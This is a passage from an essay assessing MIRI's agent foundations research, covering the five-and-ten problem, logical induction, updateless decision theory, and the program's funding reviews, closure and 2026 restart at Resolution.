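That problem is hard even without predictors or copies. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe an agent that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own program and the program that describes its world, and it searches for proofs of statements of this form:

If I take the $5, I get *x*, and if I take the $10, I get *y*.

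If the agent finds a proof in which *x* is larger than *y*, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10. With enough time to search, it always takes the $5.

The reason is Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If a formal system proves the statement "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true", it also proves *P*. This follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. If the system did not prove *P*, adding "not *P*" as an axiom would give a consistent system. The enlarged system could infer that the original system does not prove *P*, and this would amount to the enlarged system proving its own consistency, which no consistent system of this kind can do.

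Now let *P* be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0".

1. Suppose *P* is provable. The agent eventually finds the proof, sees that 5 is more than 0, and takes the $5.
2. The agent then gets $5, so the first half of *P* is true. The second half is also true, because in logic an if-then statement with a false condition counts as true, and the agent does not take the $10.
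3. The formal system can go through steps 1 and 2 itself, so it proves that if *P* is provable then *P* is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system proves *P*. The agent finds this proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Every step is valid, but "if I take the $10, I get $0" is true only because the agent does not take the $10.

The obvious repairs fail too. An agent that looks for the shortest proofs first takes the $10 in this simple world, but in a world that is harder to predict, the shortest proof may again be spurious. Making the agent uncertain about its own action does not reliably help. An agent that always takes the left path might believe it would go right only if a cosmic ray struck its circuits and made it insane, so it would keep going left for a bad reason. An agent can also force itself to try every action at random now and then, but what it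 learns from the results can mislead it. Suppose it is applying for a job as a security guard and the interviewer can read its program. Stealing once at random may do it no harm, but the interviewer would reject an agent that is disposed to steal.

The five-and-ten problem is better evidence of a real gap than the gun that unloads itself, because a version of it arises even outside formal logic. An agent that uses conditional probabilities instead of proofs has to divide zero by zero to evaluate an action it is certain not to take. Demski and Garrabrant take the example to show that nobody can yet explain how people correctly evaluate options they are sure to reject. They do not expect real machines to take the $5 instead of the $10.

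Löb's theorem can also help agents. Soares and Fallenstein cite a 2014 result by Bárász and colleagues about programs that read each other's code before playing a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. One such program cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and defects otherwise. Suppose it plays against a copy of itself. If "both cooperate" is provable, both programs find the proof and cooperate, which makes the statement true. By Löb's theorem, the statement is provable, so they do cooperate. An opponent that always defects gains nothing against them. The result establishes what these particular programs do, but it does not give a general way to evaluate actions.

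### Trusting a successor

Suppose an AI system acts only after proving that an action is safe. Before it can build a smarter successor that follows the same rule, it has to prove that whatever the successor proves to be safe really is safe. It cannot check the successor's actions in advance, because if it could foresee all of them, the successor would not be smarter.

Löb's theorem prevents a parent agent from trusting the proofs of a successor that uses the same axioms. For any particular action, the parent can prove "if this action is provably safe, then it is safe" only if it can already prove the action safe. If it could prove the general statement, it could prove every action safe, including the dangerous ones. A parent can trust a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation can prove less than the one before.

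An agent that trusts its later self without a proof can fail in the opposite way. If it has to press a button at some point, it may leave the job to tomorrow's self every day and never press it. Demski and Garrabrant wrote in 2019 that the known solutions covered only limited kinds of agents, such as those that stop searching once they find a good enough result.

### Logical induction

Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about mathematical truths. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, as every mathematical truth does. The laws of probability then require a reasoner to be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even if nobody has calculated it. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) promised a "major breakthrough in logical uncertainty", and it appeared that September.

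*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's probabilities as market prices. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. Meanwhile, a separate program slowly proves theorems. The reasoner meets the logical induction criterion if no trader whose strategy a computer can work out reasonably fast (in polynomial time) can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

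Many properties of good reasoning follow from this one requirement. If a statement costs 30 cents and its negation costs 50, a trader can buy both for 80 cents and is certain to receive $1. If prices kept allowing this, the trader could profit without limit, so in the long run the two prices must add up to $1. A trader could also profit without limit from a price that kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, by buying low and selling high, so every price must settle. If late digits of π are hard to predict, the price of the statement that a given one is a 7 settles near 10 cents. Prices also come to reflect patterns among theorems, often long before anyone could prove the individual cases.

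Garrabrant and colleagues also constructed an algorithm that meets the criterion. It lists the permitted traders, combines them into one firm, gives those later in the list less money, and each day looks for prices at which the firm earns almost nothing. Such prices might not exist if traders could change their orders abruptly. For the statement "the price of this statement today is below 50 cents", no price would be stable if traders bought at any price under 50 cents and sold at any other. They therefore require orders to change continuously with the price, which guarantees that a stable price exists. A reasoner that uses these prices as its beliefs can then have accurate beliefs about itself, and mostly trust its future beliefs, without the paradoxes that arise for a reasoner who relies on proof.

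The algorithm requires an enormous amount of computation because it tries out every efficient strategy by brute force, and its inventors describe its running time as "abysmal". They also proved that no logical inductor has a computable deadline by which the price of each provable statement will be close to $1. With such a deadline, anyone could test whether a statement is provable by waiting until then and checking whether its price is still too low, but no general procedure can decide what is provable.

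Logical induction is still an advance by the standard that logic-based planning failed to meet, because it removes an idealization from earlier theories of rational belief, which assumed that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Researchers outside MIRI have also built on the result. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls it the "crown jewel" of work on logical uncertainty.

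"Logical Induction" did not solve the five-and-ten problem. In 1993 a mathematician could say something sensible about what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. Now that the theorem has been proved, anything follows from its falsehood. A logical inductor's probability for a disproved statement falls to zero, and Garrabrant and colleagues could not guarantee that its answers to "what if?" questions about the statement are reasonable. An agent that knows it will take the $5 needs to ask this kind of question about what would happen if it took the $10.

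### Updateless decision theory

Wei Dai, an independent researcher, proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009, and MIRI later developed FDT along similar lines. An updateless agent follows the policy it would have chosen before it learned anything about its situation.

Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, she gives the agent $100 only if the agent would have paid after heads. The coin lands heads. A causal or evidential agent refuses, since paying now gains it nothing. An updateless agent pays, because a policy of paying is worth ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45 on average and a policy of refusing is worth nothing.

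Demski and Garrabrant give an example that does not require a perfect predictor. Alice draws a high or a low card and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability *p* that the card is high, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. If the card is low, she is tempted to show it and lose nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob can infer that a hidden card is high, which costs her $1 half the time, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob says ½ and she loses only 25 cents each time, so an updateless player keeps the card hidden.

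Such an agent needs a past self that could foresee every situation, but real agents keep meeting situations they did not foresee. Planning for every situation is also a huge task, since 50 possible observations with two actions each give 2⁵⁰ policies to compare.

In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport sketch the latest theorems about UDT, which they believe are the first published tiling theorems for it. A property "tiles" when an agent that has it has no wish to change it. This is the question about successors again, but for agents that reason with probabilities. Löb's theorem does not block such agents in the same way.

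The tiling theorem for UDT 1.1, which chooses a whole policy at once, assumes only that results depend on what the agent does and not on how it is built. But such an agent has no later decisions left to trust. UDT 1.0 makes one decision at a time, which is more realistic, but its decisions can work against each other. Suppose the agent must press a red or a green button twice, without remembering the first choice, and gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice is more than two-thirds likely to be red, it presses red. The simplest theorem for UDT 1.0 assumes that such conflicts don't occur. Demski and colleagues concede that the agent then trusts itself only because of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its decisions are good, and they then try weaker assumptions. They write that tiling theorems are still far from giving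 significant practical advice.

### Dai's doubts about his own theory

In September 2023 Dai wrote that he was no longer sure UDT was on the right track. His *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023) lists seven problems the theory had exposed or left unsolved, and calls most of them "wide open". The problems include what to do about people who care specially about themselves rather than about all their copies, how humans can use a theory that requires access to their own source code, and how to define logical counterfactuals.

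One of the seven undermines the main argument for FDT and UDT, that agents who follow them end up richer. Suppose two updateless agents and one causal agent are paired at random for a prisoner's dilemma, and nobody knows whom they face. Mutual cooperation pays $3 each, mutual defection pays $1 each, and a lone defector gets $5 while the other player gets nothing. An updateless agent faces the other updateless agent half the time. If both cooperate, each averages $1.50, which beats the $1 each would get if both defected, so they cooperate. The causal agent defects, and because it always faces a cooperator, it gets $5. If it became updateless too, it would get only $3.

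Vanessa Kosoy replied that any theory can lose to something in this way. In a game of chicken, where two drivers head toward each other and the one who swerves loses, any sensible driver would swerve to avoid a rock, but that is no reason for drivers to imitate rocks. Dai answered that a rock is not a decision theory, whereas the causal agent follows one and has a good reason not to give it up. Dai's answer is stronger against anyone who defends UDT by its payoffs, but Kosoy's example does show that no theory can get the highest payoff against every opponent, so payoff is a poor test for either side.

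### The best case for progress

Kosoy also claimed that all seven problems come down to two questions within infra-Bayesianism, a framework she developed with Alex Appel. MIRI (2020) named infra-Bayesianism and Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames as its most interesting public work of that year.

An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis has to assign a probability to everything the agent might observe, so an agent smaller than its world can never have a fully correct one. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe part of the world, such as every second digit in a sequence being 0, and leave the rest open. The agent picks the action with the best guaranteed average result, whatever the rest of the world is like.

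In 2021 Kosoy extended the framework to naturalized induction, the problem of agents that are programs running inside the universe they study. In this version, the agent cannot treat any experience as worse than no experience at all, which Kosoy calls the monotonicity problem. She considers this serious if the theory is meant to apply to people, and solving it is one of her two questions. The other concerns agents that start by demanding their best possible outcome and gradually lower their demands until they can agree. While explaining this idea to Dai, Kosoy found that some of her claims about it were wrong and withdrew them. Dai, who had not studied the mathematics, continued to call most of the problems wide open.

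Reflective oracles, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced in 2015, let agents reason about other agents as powerful as themselves without an infinite regress. However, they require unlimited computing power, and Kosoy points out in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that all the agents must use the same oracle, as if a single designer had built them.

Cartesian frames describe situations without fixing in advance where the agent ends and its environment begins. The same events can be framed as one person's choices or as a team's, and the mathematics relates the two descriptions. This gives researchers a better language for the problem, but it doesn't tell them how an agent should choose an action.

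Newer work on concepts includes Sam Eisenstat's Condensation (2025), a mathematical theory of how a mind should organize information into reusable variables. It may help with ontology identification, where, for example, an agent that wants diamonds has to connect its concept of a diamond with a detailed model of physics. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen lists understanding concepts, trust and better foundations for game theory as projects that Eisenstat, Demski, Garrabrant and others began in 2026. The field is therefore still producing new ideas, some of which address problems from the original agenda.

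### The score

In this table, "restated" means that researchers replaced a problem with another one that is clearer but still unsolved.

| Problem from 2014 | Score | Last main advance |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalized induction | Partly solved | 2021, Kosoy's extension of infra-Bayesianism |
| Ontology identification | Restated | 2025, Condensation |
| Theory of counterfactuals | Restated | 2017, functional decision theory |
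| Logical counterfactuals | Open | 2014, cooperation by proof |
| Impossible possibilities | Solved in principle | 2016, logical induction |
| Logical priors | Partly solved | 2016, logical induction |
| Vingean reflection | Partly solved | 2025, tiling theorems for UDT |
| Löbian obstacle | Partly solved | 2016, logical induction |

Some of these scores are debatable. Logical induction might count as a full solution for logical priors, since its probabilities never become certain without proof and a computer can approximate them. But the agenda's goal was "satisfactory" priors, and nobody has settled what that means. Someone who finds the monotonicity problem unacceptable might also score naturalized induction as merely restated.

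One of the eight problems has a solution, but it is too slow to use. Only one of Dai's seven problems, logical counterfactuals, was on the 2014 list by name. By a simple count, researchers have found new problems faster than they have solved old ones. This count may understate progress, because several of the new problems could have a common cause. Kosoy's claim that two results would settle all seven is therefore worth testing, which she can do by publishing those results.

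The lack of an agreed test is a more serious difficulty. Garrabrant and colleagues admitted that nobody knew what would count as a satisfactory theory of logical uncertainty, but they got around this by finding one criterion that implies many of the properties people already wanted. Decision theory has no such criterion. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) simulated competition between agents following FDT and agents following the other two theories, and FDT did well. But a philosopher who thinks Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality has no reason to accept payoffs as the measure, and Dai's three-player game shows that the winner depends on who else is playing.

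The score is mixed. Work on logical uncertainty made clear progress in 2016, and work on trust and on agents inside their world continues to progress slowly. Work on the central question of decision theory, how to evaluate an action that the agent will not take, has stalled. The question was last restated in 2017, and the five-and-ten problem still has no accepted solution. No theorem rules out an answer, so the question is not a dead end. The clearest sign of renewed progress would be a criterion for counterfactuals that implies taking the $10, just as the rule against unlimited profits implies consistent prices.

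## How agent foundations was reviewed, cut and restarted

Donors had to decide whether to fund agent foundations long before anyone could know which of its eight problems would be solved. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that had recently begun to fund work on AI risk, tried to assess whether the program merited a grant. Its staff published their conclusions and doubts, so readers can now compare what the staff expected with what happened.

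### The 2016 review

MIRI submitted five papers and results from the previous 18 months that it considered especially good. Four dealt with uncertainty about unproved mathematical claims. The fifth, a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, dealt with how a computer system can reason reliably about computations like its own.

Open Philanthropy's technical advisors were Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them reviewed each of the four papers in detail. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student also wrote reviews. Daniel Dewey, a program officer at Open Philanthropy, spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the research was supposed to make advanced AI safer.

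Most reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Fallenstein and Kumar's paper was the clearest exception, since its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written it. The advisors compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years, a harsh judgment of an organization that had spent $1.65 million in 2015 alone. The judgment did not cover all of MIRI's work, because Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff to learn what an additional researcher would contribute.

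The advisors generally did not believe that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for reducing the risks from AI. They agreed most strongly that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, produced AI that transformed society within 20 years.

Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to pay for four to six more researchers, but gave it $500,000 instead. It made the grant partly for reasons unrelated to the theorems: MIRI had described the alignment problem in detail when almost nobody else did, it had drawn capable people into the field, and its senior staff had given the review a good deal of their time. Open Philanthropy's staff were also unsure of their verdict, because few people were qualified to judge the work and Christiano, who had thought about the subject longest,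 tended to be the most optimistic of the advisors. The staff said they would probably stop renewing the grant in two or three years unless they saw a stronger case that the research was valuable.

Before the review, MIRI predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed, whether or not it had made substantial progress, unless they had time for much more discussion. If that was right, the review was weak evidence. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 50% chance that MIRI has made substantial progress, and that reviewers would be unimpressed 70% of the time if it had and 90% of the time if it hadn't. An unimpressed reviewer then lowers the donor's estimate only to about 44%. But the prediction isn't a reason to dismiss every bad review, because Fallenstein and Kumar's reviewer was impressed without any special tutoring, so an outsider could recognize good work of this kind.

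The choice of papers limited the review more than the reviewers' taste did. None of the five results was about decision theory, so the review could not show whether researchers were getting closer to an account of counterfactuals, a problem on which work has since stalled. The fifth result was logical induction, which turned out to be the program's greatest success. MIRI had not written it up yet and had asked for confidentiality, so only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it, after an in-person presentation.

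### One expert and $3.75 million

In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, which was not far below the amount it had refused to give the year before. The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by one machine learning researcher, whom it did not name. This person was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation among machine learning researchers. Open Philanthropy had never found anyone of that standing who was as excited about MIRI's technical work.

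Its other advisors' opinions still left it skeptical, but it now thought there was a much more robust case that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". It had also made several other AI safety grants by then, and worried less that a large one to MIRI would look like an endorsement.

A donor looking for unlikely but very valuable successes may be more encouraged by one enthusiastic expert among many doubters than by general mild approval. But the new review was mainly evidence about whether MIRI could do excellent technical work. The more serious doubt in 2016 had been whether such work, however excellent, would help make AI systems safe.

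The grant was also for general support, so MIRI could spend it as it saw fit. Early in 2017, MIRI moved much of its effort to a different program, whose results it did not publish. The best result in agent foundations therefore raised money for an organization whose main interest was shifting to other work.

### Dewey's estimates and MIRI's replies

Dewey explained his own view in 2017. He agreed with MIRI that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfying and that certain mistakes in the design of an advanced AI system could be catastrophic. His doubts were about whether this research would prevent them. He gave rough probabilities:

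- About 25% that the theory would apply to early advanced AI systems.
- About 20% that a mature version would significantly help people build aligned systems, if they had done relatively little other alignment research.
- About 75% that other research was more promising, above all training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of.
- About 10% that the theory would significantly help once he allowed for that other research. He considered this the number that mattered for decisions.

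Dewey based his low estimate of applicability mostly on precedent. He knew of no case of anyone using a complete mathematical description of ideal reasoning to find, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. AIXI and Solomonoff induction, the idealized predictor on which AIXI is based, had been available for years, but the most he had heard was that two accomplished researchers found AIXI a useful source of inspiration. He also suspected that any faithful approximation would take too much computation to run. He wrote that attempts to apply such theories to existing systems would be very informative and were the most likely way for him to become more optimistic.

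He also took the small number of supporters among AI researchers as evidence. MIRI's unusual style and its position outside universities could explain some of this, but other topics MIRI had proposed, such as corrigibility, had attracted academics. Few philosophers had taken up MIRI's ideas on decision theory either, but he blamed poor communication for that, because a very small number of philosophers he trusted thought highly of the ideas and he had seen no good objections. Schwarz and MacAskill published objections within about two years, which weakens this part of his assessment.

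Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, replied that small early choices can make a system very hard to align later. In the early 1970s, the designers of the C programming language marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. The choice seemed minor, but programmers are still fixing the security flaws it causes. Soares did not expect every flaw to be catastrophic. He thought it more likely that a careful team would see that its system was misaligned but be unable to fix it in time.

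Soares answered the point about the lack of applications by saying that AIXI had little influence because it mostly combined ideas researchers were already using. He thought Shannon, Turing and Bayes were better examples of what basic theory can do for engineers. But these are successes chosen in hindsight, so they don't show how often programs of this kind fail.

Dewey asked for an example of a foreseeable failure that the research would prevent. Soares said there was usually no simple match between an open problem and a type of failure. A better understanding of counterfactuals, for instance, should help with deception, unstable goals and other problems. Basic research often does help in this diffuse way, but the answer left a donor with nothing to check before the theory was finished.

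Another reader raised a better objection to Dewey's comparison, pointing out that Christiano's proposals for learning from people had received far less scrutiny than MIRI's. They might have looked more promising only because fewer people had searched for their flaws.

### Four arguments for the same research

Dewey and his colleagues spent more than 100 hours trying to write down a detailed case for the agenda and never produced one that seemed both persuasive and faithful to MIRI's views. One reason may be that its supporters were making several different cases. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, separated four of them. They did not say what would refute each one, but it follows fairly directly from what the argument requires:

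| Argument | Claim | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | The research clarifies some topics that matter for safety | No safety researcher uses the results, or they do more to make AI powerful than to make it safe |
| Deconfusion | Nobody can align advanced AI while people are so confused about what agents are | The questions get no clearer, or people align advanced AI without clearer ones |
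| Precise specification | Researchers can find a theory exact enough to build at least one aligned system from the ground up | Nobody finds such a theory in time, or it is too costly to build with |
| Prediction | Researchers can find a theory exact enough to foresee roughly what any agent will do, however people built it | The theory fails for agents that already exist, such as people and language models |

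The incidental utility argument is the easiest to defend and the least useful to a donor, because it does not imply that this research is better than any other. The other three arguments all include the claim that alignment is impossible without this research, so anyone who accepts one of them must also believe that the more popular machine learning approaches will probably fail.

Rice and Manheim explain the difference between precise specification and prediction as the difference between "there exists" and "for all". Engineers building an aligned system need a theory that covers one design, which they can choose because they understand it, whereas predicting arbitrary agents requires a theory that also covers systems whose inner workings nobody understands. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had argued for prediction, although some critics seemed to attribute that goal to MIRI.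 John Wentworth, an independent-minded supporter of alignment theory, did argue for it.

Critics have rejected precise specification on two grounds. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubted that a precise theory of rationality exists. He thought MIRI's theories would always resemble useful analogies, which can guide somebody working one step away from them but cannot support further layers of engineering. Dewey doubted that engineers could use such a theory even if they had it. Producing the theory would be enough to refute Shah, but somebody would also have to build something with it to refute Dewey.

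How to judge the score from the previous section depends on which argument one accepts. If the purpose is deconfusion, stating an unsolved problem more clearly counts as success, and researchers have done at least that for seven of the eight problems of 2014. If the purpose is to build an aligned agent, only usable solutions count, and there are none. MIRI's researchers mostly argued for deconfusion. Abram Demski, for example, said he doubted that there was a "true decision theory" to discover, but thought safety work was fairly hopeless while people were so confused.

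Deconfusion is a reasonable aim for early-stage research, but it makes a stall very hard to detect. Researchers can restate a problem more clearly for decades, with no agreed point at which they understand it well enough to start building. A donor who accepts the argument for deconfusion should ask for evidence that someone outside the program has used one of the new concepts to do something they could not do before.

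Wei Dai raised a different concern, that better theories of decision-making might make AI systems more capable sooner, leaving less time to make them safe. In 2012 he gave this as a reason he had stopped his own research on decision theory.

### Theory without experiments

Dewey had asked for attempts to apply the theory to existing systems. Alex Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, explained why a researcher might not make any. Altair wants to understand something real, so the work is not pure mathematics. But the powerful agents it concerns do not exist yet and would be too dangerous to create for an experiment, and Altair thinks existing AI models do not display the phenomenon being studied. Researchers already know the underlying laws, such as the mathematics of computation and the rules by which networks learn, and have to work out what follows from them. Altair felt that being asked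 about experiments was like being asked "why I haven't soldered up a prototype".

Altair supported this with two precedents. Alan Turing worked out the theory of computation in 1936 by thinking about it, and people developed much of the theory of quantum computing before they could build a quantum computer.

One critic replied that such successes are memorable because they are rare. Most elegant mathematics is never put to practical use, and only experiments show which part will be. The critic added that Altair can already study agents, since people are generally intelligent and current AI models are cheap to question. If the theory explains neither, there is little reason to expect it to fit the first very powerful AI, which may be just as messy. A defender of the field answered that most experiments also produce nothing useful, and listed ideas that began as pure reasoning, including Einstein's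 thought experiments about simultaneity. The critic accepted the examples but noted that scientists trusted those ideas only after testing them.

Another critic compared the field to string theory, whose distinctive effects appear only at energies far beyond the reach of any collider. In the critic's view, agent foundations researchers have also chosen a subject that nobody can test, idealized superintelligence.

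Altair replied that the critic had misunderstood the aim, which is to explain agency in general and to make testable predictions about current and near-future systems. The critic asked to see some of these predictions. Altair had said in another reply that there was no theory to test yet after a little more than three years of work, and that it might take a few more years.

That reply weakens both the comparison with string theory and the essay itself. If the finished theory will make predictions about current systems, then those systems already show some of what it describes, and researchers can start checking their assumptions against them now. Altair reports worrying constantly about whether assumptions match reality, and an experiment is often a quicker way to check.

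The precedents are also weaker than they look. One commenter recalled that Turing was answering Hilbert's question about a decision procedure, not trying to build better computers. Altair admitted not being very confident about the history. Hilbert's question was precise, so Turing could tell when he had answered it. Quantum computing is a better example of theory preceding machines, but its theorists started from quantum mechanics, which physicists had been testing for decades. Agent foundations researchers have no tested theory of agents.

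One comment did describe the kind of evidence Dewey had asked for. The commenter had predicted that language models, without extra training, would be fairly good at continuing sequences generated in the way Solomonoff induction assumes, and reported that they apparently are. Peter Bloem had found that first training a model on a similar task made it better at predicting ordinary text. The commenter called the connection very loose. Still, an idealized theory led to a true claim about real models, although nobody has yet used it to find or fix a fault in one. Solomonoff induction also long predates agent foundations.

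### The program that failed in 2020

In December 2020 MIRI announced that the undisclosed research program it began in 2017 had "largely failed". MIRI had continued to work on agent foundations alongside that program. When a reader took the announcement to mean that MIRI was giving up its approach to agent foundations, a MIRI employee corrected them.

Researchers in the undisclosed program had looked for a new way to build AI that people could align, without using gradient descent. Gradient descent trains a neural network by adjusting its numbers in small steps to reduce its errors. The program had been MIRI's largest focus for several years. In 2019 MIRI still reported steady progress, though it was disappointed with the concrete results. By the end of 2020, Soares and MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, no longer had enough hope in the program to give it most of their effort.

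Soares could not say whether the team had carried out the idea badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong. Whatever the cause, the slow pace was one reason to stop, because he thought powerful AI might arrive before the work was finished. He wrote that if alignment research goes slowly enough, "we're better off giving up and pivoting" to projects that have a real chance of succeeding in time.

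MIRI's leaders deserve respect for stopping, after about four years, the project they had been most excited about, which few founders of a research program manage to do. But they had kept the work secret for fear of helping others build dangerous AI, so nobody outside could examine what had gone wrong. As with Cyc, outsiders learned that the program had disappointed its leaders but very little about why.

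In 2020, MIRI budgeted more than four times what it had spent in 2015 and received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's staff had written in 2016 that they would probably stop funding MIRI within two or three years unless they saw a stronger case for the research. The review of logical induction strengthened the case for agent foundations, but by 2020 that was no longer MIRI's main work. Open Philanthropy may have had good private reasons to continue, but the public could not tell whether MIRI had met the condition.

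### The closing of the team and its return

MIRI supported agent foundations on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022. In 2023 it made policy and public communication its priorities, because its leaders thought that only an international halt to the development of very powerful AI would leave enough time for alignment research. Most of its researchers answered a poll that fall, and their median estimate was that artificial general intelligence was nine years away. One staff member recorded a dissent, arguing that research was still what MIRI did best.

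The agent foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, left MIRI at the end of June 2024. MIRI called the team's work "stellar" but said they parted because, as AI advanced, Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic that such research would produce significant results soon enough. The leadership had considered giving the team a new focus, or making it an independent group with its own restricted funds under MIRI's legal umbrella, but had rejected both options.

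One commenter found this puzzling, because people who campaign for a pause in AI development want time for something, and alignment theory is an obvious use for it. Suppose there is a 20% chance of having enough time and a 10% chance that the theory succeeds given enough time. The chance of success is then 2%. If the campaign raises the chance of having enough time to 40%, the chance of success doubles to 4%. So a donor who believes more in MIRI's campaign should also value the research more.

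A MIRI employee answered that the leadership did not have enough hope in agent foundations in particular, though the employee was glad the research existed. Soares and Yudkowsky had also concluded that people with today's level of intelligence should not try to align such systems at all. They wanted humanity to find ways to make people smarter first, then leave alignment to those smarter people. In the calculation, they had lowered the 10% as well as the 20%. The official explanation mentions only the deadline, so it understates how much confidence in the theory itself had fallen.

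The closure was hard on the researchers. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), Demski wrote that the discussions leading up to it, followed by grant and job applications, had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year. But a supporter who had drafted an open letter against the decision dropped it after talking to the team. He had come to think the researchers would do better in an organization that believed in their work.

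In 2026, Demski and Garrabrant joined Resolution, a large nonprofit that researchers from Britain's AI Security Institute and the research group Timaeus founded to combine alignment theory with automated research. The other members of its new agent foundations team are Jeremy Gillen, Sam Eisenstat and Kaarel Hänni. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, its only initial funder is Coefficient Giving, the name that Open Philanthropy adopted in November 2025. The grantmaker that found the agenda's potential limited in 2016 is therefore funding it again, this time as one of many research efforts in a larger organization.

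The expected arrival of superintelligence has not moved later. Gillen writes that the research is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and that delaying superintelligence is generally more important than technical safety work. MIRI's leaders said much the same when they closed the old team, but Gillen favors continuing the research because the knowledge would still be needed if there turns out to be more time. The team also hopes that AI will speed up its research, though Gillen does not know by how much.

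### Did the field leave because the problems were hard?

By the time MIRI closed its team, most alignment researchers were working on other things. Wentworth (2024) argued in *The Field of AI Alignment* that their choice of topics was weak evidence about which problems matter. He compared the field to a drunk man who has lost his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

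Part of his explanation doesn't require anyone to have judged badly. Suppose Alice picks a hard and important problem, while Bob picks an easy one that matters less. After a few months, Alice correctly sees that she is getting nowhere and leaves. Bob has results, so he stays and donors keep funding him. If 100 newcomers split evenly between hard and easy problems, and 80% of those on hard problems and 20% of those on easy ones leave each year, then after two years 2 people remain on hard problems and 32 on easy ones. About 94% of the field works on easy problems, and that share would be the same even if the easy problems were worthless.

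Wentworth also thinks many newcomers glimpse the hard part of a problem, see no way to begin, and turn to something easier without quite admitting it. He proposed recruiting people with roughly the technical skill of a physics PhD and giving them a community of their own.

Later reviewers disagreed about the essay. One called it insightful, though he thought people can also do excellent work by following their curiosity, without confronting the central problem directly. Another found it harmful on balance. He said Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of people entering the field, and that much of what Wentworth called searching under the streetlight was a sensible preference for tractable problems.

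The selection argument is sound but limited, and it supports the earlier point that a program's loss of popularity is weak evidence against it. But Wentworth assumes that the popular work is irrelevant, and says he does not argue for this in the essay. His explanation of why people flinch also fits too many cases, because he can say that anyone who leaves a hard problem flinched, whether the problem was important or a dead end.

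The same selection happens within agent foundations. Soares and Fallenstein chose their original problems partly because they looked tractable. Theorists can publish a theorem about an idealized agent, but they may have nothing to publish if they try to connect that agent to a neural network. MIRI's pessimism probably drove people away too. One researcher observed that when the best-known supporters of an approach seemed to declare defeat, many others concluded that all similar approaches were doomed.

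### The 2016 verdicts ten years later

The reviewers' most specific forecast has held up well so far. Half of the 20 years it covers have passed, and the most capable AI systems are products of deep learning. In 2026 Resolution wrote that superintelligence might arrive within a few years and that no nonprofit working on alignment theory had yet affected deep learning at the scale of the leading systems. Resolution's founders want theory to succeed, so they have no motive to understate its influence. The forecast could still prove wrong if the new team finds a use for its ideas in leading deep learning systems.

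The reviewers were half right about progress. Logical induction was a major result, and they might have been less dismissive of work on logical uncertainty if they could have read the finished paper. Their low opinion fits decision theory better, although they reviewed none of it. Donors would have learned more from a second review in 2019 or 2020 that included decision theory than from another round of opinions on logical induction.

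Dewey was right that learning from people would have more practical influence. Training models on human feedback became the main alignment technique. Whether it is enough for systems much more capable than people is still disputed, and Resolution's founders doubt that the leading companies' methods will give anyone good reason for confidence before such a system exists. So MIRI's claim that alignment is impossible without a theory of agents remains open, partly because nobody has been able to test it.

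Donors in 2016 should have worried most about the missing link between the theorems and real systems. Dewey was sympathetic, had access to MIRI's staff and spent 100 hours on the question, but he could neither find a working example nor write a convincing account of how one would come about. His failure was a reason to make any large grant conditional on an attempt to apply the theory, even to a small system, though it didn't prove that the research was useless.

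People still argue about whether Open Philanthropy should have given MIRI more. In the comments on *What just happened*, a 2026 retrospective on the field, one reader objected that a larger grant would have funded MIRI's old plan to build a safe superintelligence with a small team. Another replied that the plan's first step was to solve agent foundations, so little harm would follow if that proved too hard. The second reader is right about the harm, but a larger grant in 2016 would not have bought logical induction, which MIRI already had. Much of the money would probably have gone to the undisclosed program that MIRI gave up on in 2020.

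## ARC's heuristic arguments: making a theory testable

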